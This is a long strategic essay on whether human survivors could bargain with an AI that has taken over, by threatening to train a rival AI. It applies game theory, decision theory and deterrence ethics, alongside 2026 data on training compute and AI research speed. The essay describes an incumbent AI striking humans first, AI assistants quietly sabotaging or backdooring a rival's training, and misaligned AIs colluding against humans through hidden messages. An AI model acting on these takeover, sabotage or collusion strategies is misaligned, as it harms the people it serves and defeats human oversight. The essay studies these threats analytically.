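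But survivors would have different limits. A group whose present life was worth only 5 would start building if it thought an attack was more than 40% likely.

Suppose the incumbent puts the chance of a rival at 1% and decides to leave people alone, but sends drones over their valleys to look for chips. The most desperate group takes the drones as preparation for an attack and begins training a rival AI. The incumbent notices the group using more electricity, its estimate passes 2%, and it attacks everyone. Nobody wanted a conflict at the start, but the incumbent's search for chips helped prompt the group to start training.

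A threat would start such a spiral much closer to the point at which the incumbent would attack. The survivors could influence the incumbent only by raising its estimate of the danger, and any estimate above 2% would justify a first strike. The incumbent would know that the survivors knew this, so it might expect them to speed up their work as soon as they had made the threat.

Nuclear states reduced this fear partly by putting missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not easily destroy in a surprise attack. A state with such missiles can wait to see whether an alarm is real, and its enemy gains less by striking first. Survivors with well-hidden hardware could also wait. But a submarine carries a finished weapon, while the survivors would still have to build theirs after the attack. The incumbent might therefore still see an advantage in striking early, even if it could not find all the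 hardware.

### Giving both sides more to lose

Trade could make peace more valuable to both sides without anyone threatening to build a rival. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs legal rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They are writing about a period when human law still works and AIs are about as powerful as people.

The argument starts from a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack the other. Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, because anything less could let it regroup and strike back.

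| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Threatening the AI with legal penalties would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down or change its goals.

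Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be switched off would keep the peace on its own. Such a right burdens people and gives them little in return, so the AI would expect them to withdraw it when it became inconvenient. A concession that survivors obtained by threats would have the same weakness, with the roles reversed, because the incumbent would have to give something up every year and would always have a reason to stop.

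A contract not to attack each other would not protect the two sides either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein instead propose many small exchanges, such as computing power for a new vaccine, that courts can enforce and that benefit both sides. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expects at least that many exchanges does better by keeping the peace.

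The calculation gives future gains the same weight as present ones. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would, in general, only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange were worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, less than attacking. Peace would be the better choice in their example only if the discount were below 0.06% per exchange, so an impatient AI might attack even when a more patient one would keep trading.

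Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade encourages peace. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomised trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Conflict between Hindus and Muslims is lower today in Indian cities where the two groups traded in the past. In both cases, however, each side had something the other wanted.

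An incumbent that could do everything better than people might still want to trade with them. Suppose one of its machines could spend an hour either repairing ten solar panels or doing computing work worth 100 units. Each repair means giving up computing work worth 10 units. If a person will repair a panel for 5 units, the incumbent gains by paying them, even though the person is much slower. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein think it could keep human labour valuable long after AIs surpass people at every task. The gain would shrink if the incumbent could cheaply build more machines, and vanish if the land and energy needed to keep the worker alive were worth more than the work.

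Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer. They also leave aside AIs that could reliably overpower humanity, and the survivors' incumbent may be one of these. The survivors would also have no independent court, so they would have to rely on exchanges small enough that neither side would lose much if the other cheated, such as maintaining a power line for a week in return for a week's electricity.

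In the payoff model, trade means the incumbent would lose more by killing people. If killing them would otherwise lose it 1% of its output, and their work is worth another 3%, it would lose 4% in total. But the incumbent could still police them and keep the benefit of their work, so trade would protect their lives more than their bargaining power.

Trade would also weaken the threat to build a rival, because people would have more to lose by carrying it out. The incumbent would then have less to fear from them and less reason to strike first.

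## The case for refusing threats and for not making them

An incumbent could adopt a policy of refusing every threat, even when giving in looked better in a particular case. People who knew this would gain nothing by threatening it, so they might never try. Some philosophers also question whether people have the right to make such a threat, even if it would work.

### Why never giving in can pay

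Suppose a blackmailer has photographs that would force a politician out of a job worth £100,000 to her. He writes to demand £10,000 and has arranged for a website to publish the photographs automatically unless she pays. Once his letter arrives, paying leaves her £90,000 better off than refusing. But he wrote to her only because he expected her to pay.

Suppose the blackmailer correctly predicts whether a politician will pay 95% of the time, and writes only to those he expects to pay. A politician who always pays has a 95% chance of getting a letter and loses £9,500 on average. One who always refuses has a 5% chance of getting a letter by mistake and loses £5,000 on average. Refusing is the better policy, although any refuser who gets a letter would lose less by paying. If the blackmailer were right less than about 91% of the time, paying would be the better policy.

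Nate Soares and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky generalise this reasoning in functional decision theory. An agent following the theory asks which output of its own decision procedure would be best, given that other people may already have predicted that output. In a critical review, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains the theory's underlying intuition that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it leaves the agent well off. On that view, the politician should refuse and let the scandal come out. Under standard theories, she should pay, because the letter has already arrived. Under updateless decision theory, a related proposal, she should follow the policy that would have looked best before she knew about the letter.

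Under both theories, refusing makes sense only against people whose decision to threaten depends on how they expect the target to respond. If the blackmailer wrote to every politician regardless of who would pay, refusing would not prevent any letters, and a politician following functional decision theory would pay.

Survivors would therefore have to believe that the incumbent would refuse. It could announce a policy of refusal, but an incumbent that was secretly willing to yield would have the same reason to announce one. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes a way to make such an announcement more believable. A target who publicly declares that she will never give in would lose credibility by giving in, so the declaration gives her more reason to refuse. An incumbent facing survivors in many valleys would have an audience for such a declaration, since yielding to one valley would encourage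 the others.

### When the policy is too expensive

In the earlier example, yielding would reduce the incumbent's output by 2% and a rival would reduce it by 50%, so refusing is better only if the chance that people then build the rival is below 4%. But if yielding once would invite ten demands of the same size, the total loss from yielding would be 20%, and refusing would be better at any chance below 40%. A policy of refusing therefore suits an incumbent that expects many opportunistic threats, but is dangerous for one that faces a single desperate group.

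People sometimes threaten even targets known for refusing. *Iran and FDT*, a forum post, calls Iran the closest real example of a state that never gives in to threats, and judges that it is much worse off than it could be. The case shows that a target can refuse for years without persuading its opponents to leave it alone. One case cannot refute the theory, though, since Iran's opponents might have pressed it just as hard if it had been more yielding.

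A less rigid policy is to refuse just often enough that threats aren't worth making. If survivors had a device that built the rival after any refusal, the earlier figures imply that the incumbent would have to refuse about 70% of the time for switching it on to leave them worse off on average. If the survivors already lived almost as well as they would under a concession, refusing slightly more than 5% of the time would be enough. If those survivors miscalculated and switched the device on anyway, the incumbent would lose about 7 points on average, compared with 50 if it always refused.

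### The race to commit first

People could respond with their own policy of always carrying out their threats. Each side would then want to commit to its policy before the other did. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, calls this a commitment race and compares it to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who throws his steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees this and can still swerve. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

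In Clifton's version of the game, both drivers score 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver scores −1 and the other scores 1. If neither swerves, they crash and each scores −10. In one equilibrium, each driver goes straight at random 10% of the time, so they crash in one game in a hundred. Drivers who rush to throw out their steering wheels could crash far more often, because neither can change course after learning what the other has done.

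Clifton points out that greater transparency could help or hurt. A country that watches its neighbour closely will probably notice a doomsday device while it is still being built. But transparency also gives people more reason to commit to threats, just as a driver in a game of chicken has more reason to throw out his steering wheel if the other driver can see him do it. That reason would be strongest if the incumbent could see everything people did.

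An updateless incumbent would follow the policy that looked best before it learned what people had done, so it might refuse even people who had committed first by building their device years before the incumbent existed. People who foresaw this would have no reason to build the device. But if they built it without foreseeing this, neither side could back down.

Clifton also discusses surrogate goals, which are meant to reduce the harm done when a threat is carried out. An AI adopts an extra goal that it doesn't really value and acts as though it did, so that anyone who wants to threaten the AI will threaten that goal instead of what it does value. This would not help much against a threat to build an unaligned rival, because nobody would control the rival and survivors could not direct it towards a harmless target.

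### Early commitments and closed channels

In June 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent conflict involving advanced AI, published a broader model. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AIs, Alice and Bob, who both want the same resource. Each eventually commits to a program, a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if the talks fail. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if she can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it might hold out for at least half and fight if they disagree. If Alice insists on 50% and Bob on 70%, each does whatever it planned to do if the talks failed.

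Before they settle on programs, the AIs can make partial commitments. Alice might commit early to never accepting less than half, or hand her remaining decisions to a successor that follows a particular decision theory, and leave the details until she knows more. She then does not have to choose between making a rigid demand and surrendering to whoever commits first. Survivors could commit to never asking for more than 2% of the incumbent's output, without yet deciding what they would do after a refusal. If they could prove that this commitment was binding, it would address the incumbent's fear that each concession would lead to another demand.

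The AIs can also choose whether to learn about each other's commitments. Suppose Alice has a sophisticated program in mind but cannot yet prove to Bob that she will follow it. Bob might use the delay to commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. If she shows him that she has made herself unable to learn of his commitment, he has no reason to rush into it. DiGiovanni notes that this is risky, because Bob might do the same.

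An incumbent could try to ignore threats by refusing to hear about people's commitments. But it also has to search for hidden chips, and the drones it uses would probably find a doomsday device as well. Survivors would therefore have good reason to doubt that it was ignoring their commitments.

The model leaves out private information and commitments that are only partly believable, so it fits two AIs that can inspect each other better than it fits survivors and an incumbent. Because it does not assume that the two sides predict each other well or reach an equilibrium, Alice and Bob can lock in demands that leave both of them worse off.

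### Threats and outside options

An outside option is what someone would do if the bargaining failed. If an employee who asks for a raise has a better job offer, her manager's policy of ignoring threats will not stop her from taking it. Such a policy works by removing the reason to make a threat, so it does not affect someone who would act the same way with no hope of a concession.

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), the philosopher David Gauthier draws a similar line using two neighbouring farmers. One tells the other that he will not help with her harvest unless she helps with his. This is not a threat, because he would gain nothing by helping her for free. But if he says he will let their shared lane fall apart unless she keeps doing her part of the repairs, he is making a threat, because he needs the lane and would rather repair it alone than lose it.

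In the original tree, survivors who could expect less than 3 from standing down would build the rival anyway, so refusing to deal with them would not deter them and would leave the incumbent with 50 instead of 95. The incumbent should make a deal with these survivors, or disarm them if it would lose less that way.

Survivors who were better off would then want to look equally desperate. They might even burn their own crops until building the rival really was their best choice. An incumbent that refuses threats would have to ask why the crops had burned. If people burned them only to gain leverage, a concession would reward the tactic, so the incumbent should still refuse. But if the incumbent had caused the desperation by seizing the fields, a reputation for refusing would not have prevented it.

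To tell a threat from an offer to trade, the incumbent needs some idea of what would have happened otherwise. Without that baseline, a neighbour could describe leaving your car undamaged as a favour and ask you to pay for it. A reasonable test is whether people would have taken the same step if they had known the incumbent would give them nothing.

### A risk that is already running

Schelling proposed that a threatener create a shared risk of disaster, so that he would not have to convince anyone that he would later choose it. But an incumbent with a policy of refusing threats may fully believe the risk is real and still decline to reward people for creating it.

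If people started the dangerous training only to get a power station back, they would not have started it had they known the incumbent would refuse. The training is therefore still a threat, even though it can end in disaster without any further decision. During the fifth week of the earlier example, which had a 1% weekly risk, the incumbent's expected loss from waiting passed what it would lose by conceding. An incumbent with a policy of refusal might keep waiting after that to discourage other groups from making similar threats.

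The answer changes if people are training an AI that they hope to control and would continue regardless of what the incumbent said. Stopping would then mean giving up something they wanted, and a concession would compensate them for it. If nobody could call off the process, a concession would achieve nothing, and the incumbent would have to destroy the hardware or prepare for the rival.

### Can people deter a misaligned AI at all?

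Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), three researchers linked to Los Alamos National Laboratory, write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that a rogue AI would have different motivations from the states and human groups that defence planners usually consider, and "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Several quite different facts about an AI could make that true.

The threat can work only if the AI wants something that the rival would damage and that the AI could keep by complying. An AI that cared only about finishing a task this week would have no reason to fear a rival next year. Survivors would also be building the rival from copies of older models. If the incumbent came from the same models, the rival might share its goals, and the incumbent might welcome the help.

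The AI must also notice the threat, understand what would satisfy the people making it, take small probabilities seriously, and be able to control its own conduct. If it were really thousands of loosely coordinated systems, one of them might seize a field after the others had agreed to leave it alone. An AI capable of overpowering humanity could probably understand a threat, but people would be much less sure what it wanted.

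An incumbent might fully understand the threat and care about the damage, yet still refuse because it expects an AI with a policy of refusing threats to lose less in the long run.

### Intending something wrong

Even if the threat would work, a sincere threat involves intending to build the rival after a refusal. Building it would be a terrible act, and many people believe that intending a terrible act is wrong in itself. For example, a man who plans a murder seems no better if his intended victim dies of a heart attack first.

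In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) argues that in some cases of deterrence it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. He considers a nation that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. Unlike a murderer, who intends to kill because he wants his victim dead, the nation intends to retaliate so that it will never have to, and its intention does good by influencing the enemy.

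His argument assumes that when enormous harm is at stake and people would otherwise suffer serious injustice, one should choose the option with the best expected result, as long as it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

Kavka also finds that a rational and good person cannot form the intention to retaliate, because such a person does not intend to do what they see conclusive reasons against doing. To form it, they would have to make themselves worse, perhaps through a re-education programme that taught them to value revenge over innocent lives. Kavka treats this altered future self as another agent to whom a defender can hand the decision, like a vengeful ally or an automatic machine. He suspects that we would most admire someone who, to prevent a disaster, sincerely tried to corrupt themselves and failed.

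Kavka's argument would often not apply to survivors. He requires that the intention be very likely to deter and that the threatened harm not be much greater than the harm the threat would prevent. A threat of extinction over a power station clearly fails the second condition. A threat meant to prevent extermination might meet it, but would still have to be very likely to work. If the incumbent had already killed almost everyone, a rival would have few people left to harm, so building it might not be wrong.

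The judgement changes if people create a risk instead of promising certain disaster. Kavka distinguishes deliberately risking a death, as a driver does by speeding to hospital with a sick passenger, from risking a deliberate killing, as a mild-mannered youth does by joining a violent gang. Survivors who ran an unreliable training process would resemble the driver. They would not intend to kill anyone, so the objection to wrongful intentions would be weak in their case.

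A purely deterrent intention does no harm if it works, whereas training the rival AI could kill everyone while the incumbent was still handing over the power station. So the moral question is how much danger people may create, and for what purpose. An argument against the threat need not depend on intentions. In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan rejects the argument from wrongful intentions, even though he thinks there are strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence.

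### Is it rational to carry out a failed threat?

Leaving morality aside, Gauthier argued in 1984 that carrying out such a threat could be rational. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) reconstructs his argument as follows. Sincerely intending to retaliate gives the best expected result because it will probably prevent an attack, so forming the intention is rational. But nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational. Retaliating must therefore be rational too, even though it achieves nothing once the attack has happened.

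MacIntosh presents a reply by the philosopher Mark Vorobej, who argues that a disposition to retaliate is best before an attack, but a disposition not to retaliate is best afterwards. A rational agent should therefore change dispositions once deterrence has failed. Because the agent can foresee this change, he concludes, the original intention to retaliate was never rational.

By 1994 Gauthier had withdrawn his defence of deterrence. He now thought that people should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves them better off than if they had never made one. Survivors who threatened to build a rival and were refused would get 3 by carrying out the threat, but would have had 20 if they had said nothing. If the incumbent conceded in return for a promise of no further demands, the survivors would get 60 by keeping the promise, which is more than the 20 they would have had by saying nothing.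 Gauthier's later theory therefore supports the assurances that survivors would have to give, but not the threat.

He allows for some policies of making threats. For example, a firm might retaliate at a loss against one competitor's price cut because its policy of retaliating has protected its profits overall. But he excludes what he calls apocalyptic threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person carrying them out, because no earlier gains could make up for the disaster.

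A gamble avoids part of this objection, since chance brings about the disaster and nobody has to choose it afterwards. In the earlier example, running an 11% risk and then getting the concession was worth about 53 to people, which is better than 20 on any theory. But if the incumbent always refuses, people would run the risk and then have to stand down anyway. That would be worth only 0.89 × 20, or about 18, so they would do better not to start. Gauthier himself suggests that it may be rational to resist threats, and that making them might never be rational in a world of fully rational people.

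### If retaliation might be the best gamble

The philosopher David Lewis sides with Kavka. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), he rejects Gauthier's inference that if it is rational to form an intention, it is rational to act on it. Forming an intention to retaliate and actually retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. The people who stand ready to retaliate may deserve both praise for protecting their country and condemnation for being prepared to commit a massacre, and Lewis sees no need to combine these into a single verdict.

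He also thought the paradox had nothing to do with real nuclear deterrence. After an attack, a president would not know how much of the country was left, how many enemy missiles remained, or whether a counterattack could stop the war. Retaliating might be useless, but it might also be the only way to save the survivors. It could therefore be the best gamble available, and intending to take it would not be paradoxical.

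Lewis illustrates his point with an epidemic in which someone has accidentally locked the whole supply of antitoxin in a safe and lost the combination. The right thing to do is to find a safecracker. Dialling the combination would be quicker, but nobody knows it.

Uncertainty about the rival could make the survivors' threat respectable in the same way. In the original tree, they expected a 95% chance of extinction if they built it. If the evidence supported only a 40% chance, and people would otherwise live as well as under a concession, building it would be worth 0.6 × 60 = 36, compared with 20 for standing down. The survivors could then honestly say that they would build it if refused a concession. Building it would be an outside option, so a policy of refusing threats would not apply to it either.

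But Lewis adds that the best gamble given someone's beliefs can still be wrong if the evidence doesn't support those beliefs. Survivors would have a strong motive to persuade themselves that the odds were 40%. Lewis also thought the United States could deter an attack while intending only a useful counterattack, because even a limited nuclear strike would be terrifying. But if the evidence pointed to 95%, survivors who intended to build a rival only when it was the best gamble would have no threat to make.

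### People who did not agree to the gamble

Lewis objected to vengeance against the Soviet Union partly because most of its victims would have had no say in their government's decisions. A rival AI would likewise endanger the neighbours and children of the people who built it. Suppose 100,000 people in one valley want their power station back, and five million people survive in total. An 11% risk of extinction then amounts to 550,000 expected deaths, more than five times the valley's population.

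The earlier formula for the highest acceptable risk, 1 − R/C, shows why the others might object. For someone in a distant region whose life would be the same with or without the valley's power station, R equals C and the acceptable risk is zero. The valley could share the benefits, but the limits would still range from 80% for the most miserable people in the earlier table to 3% for the most contented. If everyone had to agree, the most contented region would set a limit too low to move the incumbent, so the incumbent could defeat the threat by treating one region well.

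A majority vote would avoid that veto, but the losing side would still not have consented, and young children and later generations could not vote at all. Kavka describes an extreme version of Kant's ethics with a strict duty not to deliberately impose serious risks on innocent people, which would forbid the gamble however good the odds were. He finds this view too one-sided. On his own assumption, the risk would have to be weighed against the injustice that the threat might prevent. Lewis would count the bystanders' deaths among the gamble's harms, but he accepts that the best available choice can still be one that kills innocent people. Gauthier's account of rationality does not settle the matter, because he judges a threat by the aims of the person who makes it.

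The case for overriding people's refusal is strongest if the incumbent is likely to kill them anyway, because standing down would also expose them to a danger they had not agreed to. If the incumbent had a 50% chance of eventually killing everyone, and taking an 11% risk would reliably prevent this, even people with nothing else to gain would be safer if their neighbours took the risk. But if the valley only wanted its electricity back, these people would have been safer if it had never made the threat.

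## Whether people could start, measure and stop the risk

Schelling could assume that his roulette box worked, but survivors would have to run an AI project with the same properties. The project would have to create a real risk of a rival AI, the incumbent would have to see that risk, both sides would need to know roughly how large it was, and the risk would have to end when the incumbent gave way.

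The examples so far have mostly assumed that people could start, measure and stop the risk. The best evidence on whether they could comes from the companies that were building the most advanced AI systems in late 2026, although survivors would have far less money, hardware and electricity than those companies had.

### How much computing power a rival would need

Training a leading AI model takes less computing power than outsiders typically estimated. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Some of the models below that figure advanced the state of the art.

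Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Ten thousand of these chips would therefore take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. They would draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as ten thousand homes, so they would be hard to hide. A thousand chips would fit in a lorry or two and be much easier to hide, but would take about eight years.

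These figures are for a 2026-level model only, and the incumbent is stronger than all of humanity. In a forum discussion of Kaplan's disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov argued that the important quantity is the computing power required for the more dangerous abilities. He reasoned that if one of Anthropic's strongest models had taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations and newer methods were three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10²⁶. A rival that could threaten the incumbent would presumably need more. Survivors could reduce the computing power needed by starting from their copies of older models.

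Better methods would help survivors most. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in AI ability to them, though he still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Survivors who had kept a record of the latest methods might get quite far with a modest number of chips, but finding new methods would be much harder.

### Building it without AI assistants

AI systems now do much of the work of building AI. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report by the testing organisation METR, measured the longest tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how many hours the tasks would take a skilled human. Public models can complete tasks of up to 27 hours, and this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

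AI agents are better at some parts of AI development than others. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that these agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. People could still do this work themselves in 2026. If AI systems come to do the rest of it, the survivors of a later AI takeover might include few engineers who had trained a model themselves.

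People would probably develop AI more slowly without AI's help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's contribution. The uncertainty range was wide, from about 1.3 to 3 times, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

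In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress implies for researchers' labour. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If better methods account for the whole increase in speed, they must be arriving two to three times as fast as before. Finding them takes labour and computing power for experiments, which Cotra treats as equally important. In her simple model, tripling the speed of research with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find, so she estimates that AI now multiplies researchers' labour by about ten, though she calls this very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally reported a figure of about twelve.

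Survivors who refused all AI help would lose that factor of ten, which in Cotra's model makes research about three times slower. If they also had a hundredth of Anthropic's researchers and a hundredth of its chips, they would need about 300 years to match one year of the company's progress in finding new methods. The model is crude, but it suggests that these survivors would have to build the rival from methods people already knew.

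People building a rival AI could work faster with AI assistants, but the incumbent might have trained or altered those assistants. Such an assistant could introduce a small error that makes the training fail, or leave the incumbent a way to take over the finished rival. People would then believe they had created a real danger when the incumbent knew they hadn't. Assistants copied before the incumbent existed and kept offline since would be safer but less capable.

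### Showing the incumbent what is being built

Outsiders find it hard to judge an AI project even when its owners want to be believed. METR had unusually deep access to Anthropic, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative before the report was published, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Survivors would have even more reason for secrecy because, as Schelling pointed out, proof of a threat can help the target defeat it.

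They could publish less sensitive figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies disclose how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee those systems, and how they allocate their computing power. If the survivors disclosed how many chips they were using for training, an incumbent would have some idea of their project's scale. But it could also estimate how much electricity the project used, which would help it find them.

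Full access might not settle the matter either. Much of the evidence METR saw had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain how to combine it. The incumbent would also have to link any danger it noticed to the people making the demand. Attribution was a key difficulty in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a simulated crisis involving rogue AI agents.

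### A planned 1% a week

A training project might not produce a steady 1% risk each week. The risk may instead jump when AI systems become capable enough to escape and grow. AI's growing part in AI research is one reason to expect a jump, since a system that could improve itself might pass several levels of ability before anyone decided to build the next one.

Suppose survivors divide their project into 100 levels of ability and move up one level a week. They don't know which level is the threshold, so they assume it is equally likely to be any of them and plan on a risk of about 1% a week. But with their equipment, the threshold must lie between levels 11 and 15. The table gives the chance of disaster each week if none has happened earlier.

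| Week | What people believe | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% |
| 10 | 1.1% | 0% |
| 11 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 13 | 1.1% | 33% |
| 15 | 1.2% | 100% |

In the earlier example, people accepted a total risk of up to 40%, and the incumbent conceded once the total passed 4%. If the incumbent shares the survivors' belief, it may concede in the fifth week, and nobody will find out that there was no danger yet. But if it keeps expecting them to give up the following week, both sides will meet disaster by week 15. The survivors will think they were unlucky, because they estimated the total risk at only 15%.

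The incumbent probably understands AI training better than the survivors do, and it might know where the threshold is. If it knew that the threshold was level 60, it could safely ignore the project for 59 weeks. The survivors would reach their 40% limit and stop in week 40, so the threat would put no pressure on the incumbent.

Keeping the project at one level would not produce a steady risk either. If level 10 is below the threshold, a second week there is as safe as the first. To maintain the pressure, people would have to keep moving to levels that nobody had tried. A capable system might also escape in any given week because of a worn cable or a careless engineer, and this risk is closer to Schelling's roulette wheel. But it begins only when the system is capable enough to threaten the incumbent if it escapes.

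An unknown threshold can still work as a threat if both sides are uncertain in roughly the same way, though their estimates can differ somewhat. Suppose people think each level adds 1% to the risk and the incumbent thinks it adds 0.1%. After 40 levels, people put the total at 40% and the incumbent puts it at 4%. People would then reach their limit just as the incumbent was about to concede. If the incumbent's estimate were any lower, people would stop before it conceded.

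### Gauges that disagree

Survivors could try to locate the danger by testing their system as it improved. One common measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on loss and cross them only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

Kaplan welcomes the proposal but points out that loss doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Survivors who relied on loss could make their system considerably more capable without seeing the measurement change.

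METR's measure of task length includes the effects of reinforcement learning, but equal steps on its scale are not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

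The estimates also become less certain for the most capable models. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) cites a model estimated to handle tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that the speed of progress barely changed under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the estimated task lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

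Results from real work can look very different. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that the task lengths extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time in its own research, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that influential forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do. Even if he is wrong about the forecasts, two sides using different measures could easily disagree by more than the factor of ten in the example above.

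None of these measures estimates the chance that a system will escape and become a rival. To estimate a weekly risk, survivors would have to convert a test score into a probability without having seen such an escape from their own equipment. They might be able to tell which of two systems was more dangerous, but the threat also depends on roughly how dangerous each one is.

### How little one pause changes

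A danger that both sides could measure would still be a poor threat if nobody could end it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called this a very substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

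The six-week delay probably postponed dangerous AI capabilities by much less than six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median estimate of two to three days, about 6% of the delay's length, from a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

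A rule that slowed research would do more. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would probably require an international agreement.

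Amodei nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that when Anthropic races, it leads other companies to race too. Each company can have its own reasons to continue even if it thinks the race is dangerous.

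The same would be true of groups of survivors, even without customers to compete for, and some groups might distrust any agreement they had not signed. If a council promised to stop, it would be speaking for people it might never have met.

### Who could promise that the danger will end?

The incumbent pays only for the part of the risk that its concession removes. Let p be the chance of a rival if it refuses and q the chance if it concedes. With w as the cost of conceding and L as the loss from a rival, it should concede only if

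(p − q) × L > w

Suppose the risk p is 20%, the loss L is 50% of the incumbent's output, and the cost of conceding w is 2% of its output. If the people making the demand control nearly all the hardware and can reduce the risk to 2%, conceding saves the incumbent an expected 9% of its output. If they are one of ten groups that create equal risks, they can reduce the risk only to 18%, so conceding saves 1%, which is less than it costs.

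The incumbent could make a separate deal with each of the ten groups, giving each one up to 1%. But each deal would encourage more people to make the same threat.

Survivors therefore have to choose between safety from attack and the ability to make a deal. Scattered, secretive groups are harder to disarm, which, as discussed earlier, raises how much people could extract. A single disciplined group can promise much more convincingly to stop, but is also a much easier target.

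Inspections might make a promise more believable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log how they use their chips so that auditors can confirm a slowdown. It argues that the basic scheme is not robust enough for this, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. For survivors with ten thousand chips, that would leave about six hundred unaccounted for. Those chips would need some 13 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the incumbent might accept the error.

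The situation would be less comfortable if people kept finding more efficient methods or had undeclared chips. In *backslashN's Shortform*, one commenter concluded from Kaplan's figures that secret AI projects are easier than the designers of one proposed international pause had assumed, so the pause could not last as long. Easier secret projects would help survivors start a rival, but would also make it harder for them to prove that they had stopped, because they would still have their knowledge after handing over their chips.

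The incumbent could also enforce the halt itself, with the negotiators helping it find the other groups. But if it could find and stop everyone else, it could probably stop the negotiators too, so it would have little reason to offer them anything.

### Whether the rival would fight the incumbent

If people did build the rival, it might make a deal with the incumbent at their expense instead of fighting it. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs with conflicting goals could cooperate against people because they would be much better at negotiating with one another. They might inspect each other's code, hide messages in ordinary text, or agree to build a successor that pursued a weighted mixture of their goals. People would be left out of such an agreement if they could not verify an AI's goals.

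The essay illustrates this with a tribe visited by two colonising nations that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. But the two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. The plot leaks, the intended victim makes a better offer, and the two nations divide the territory.

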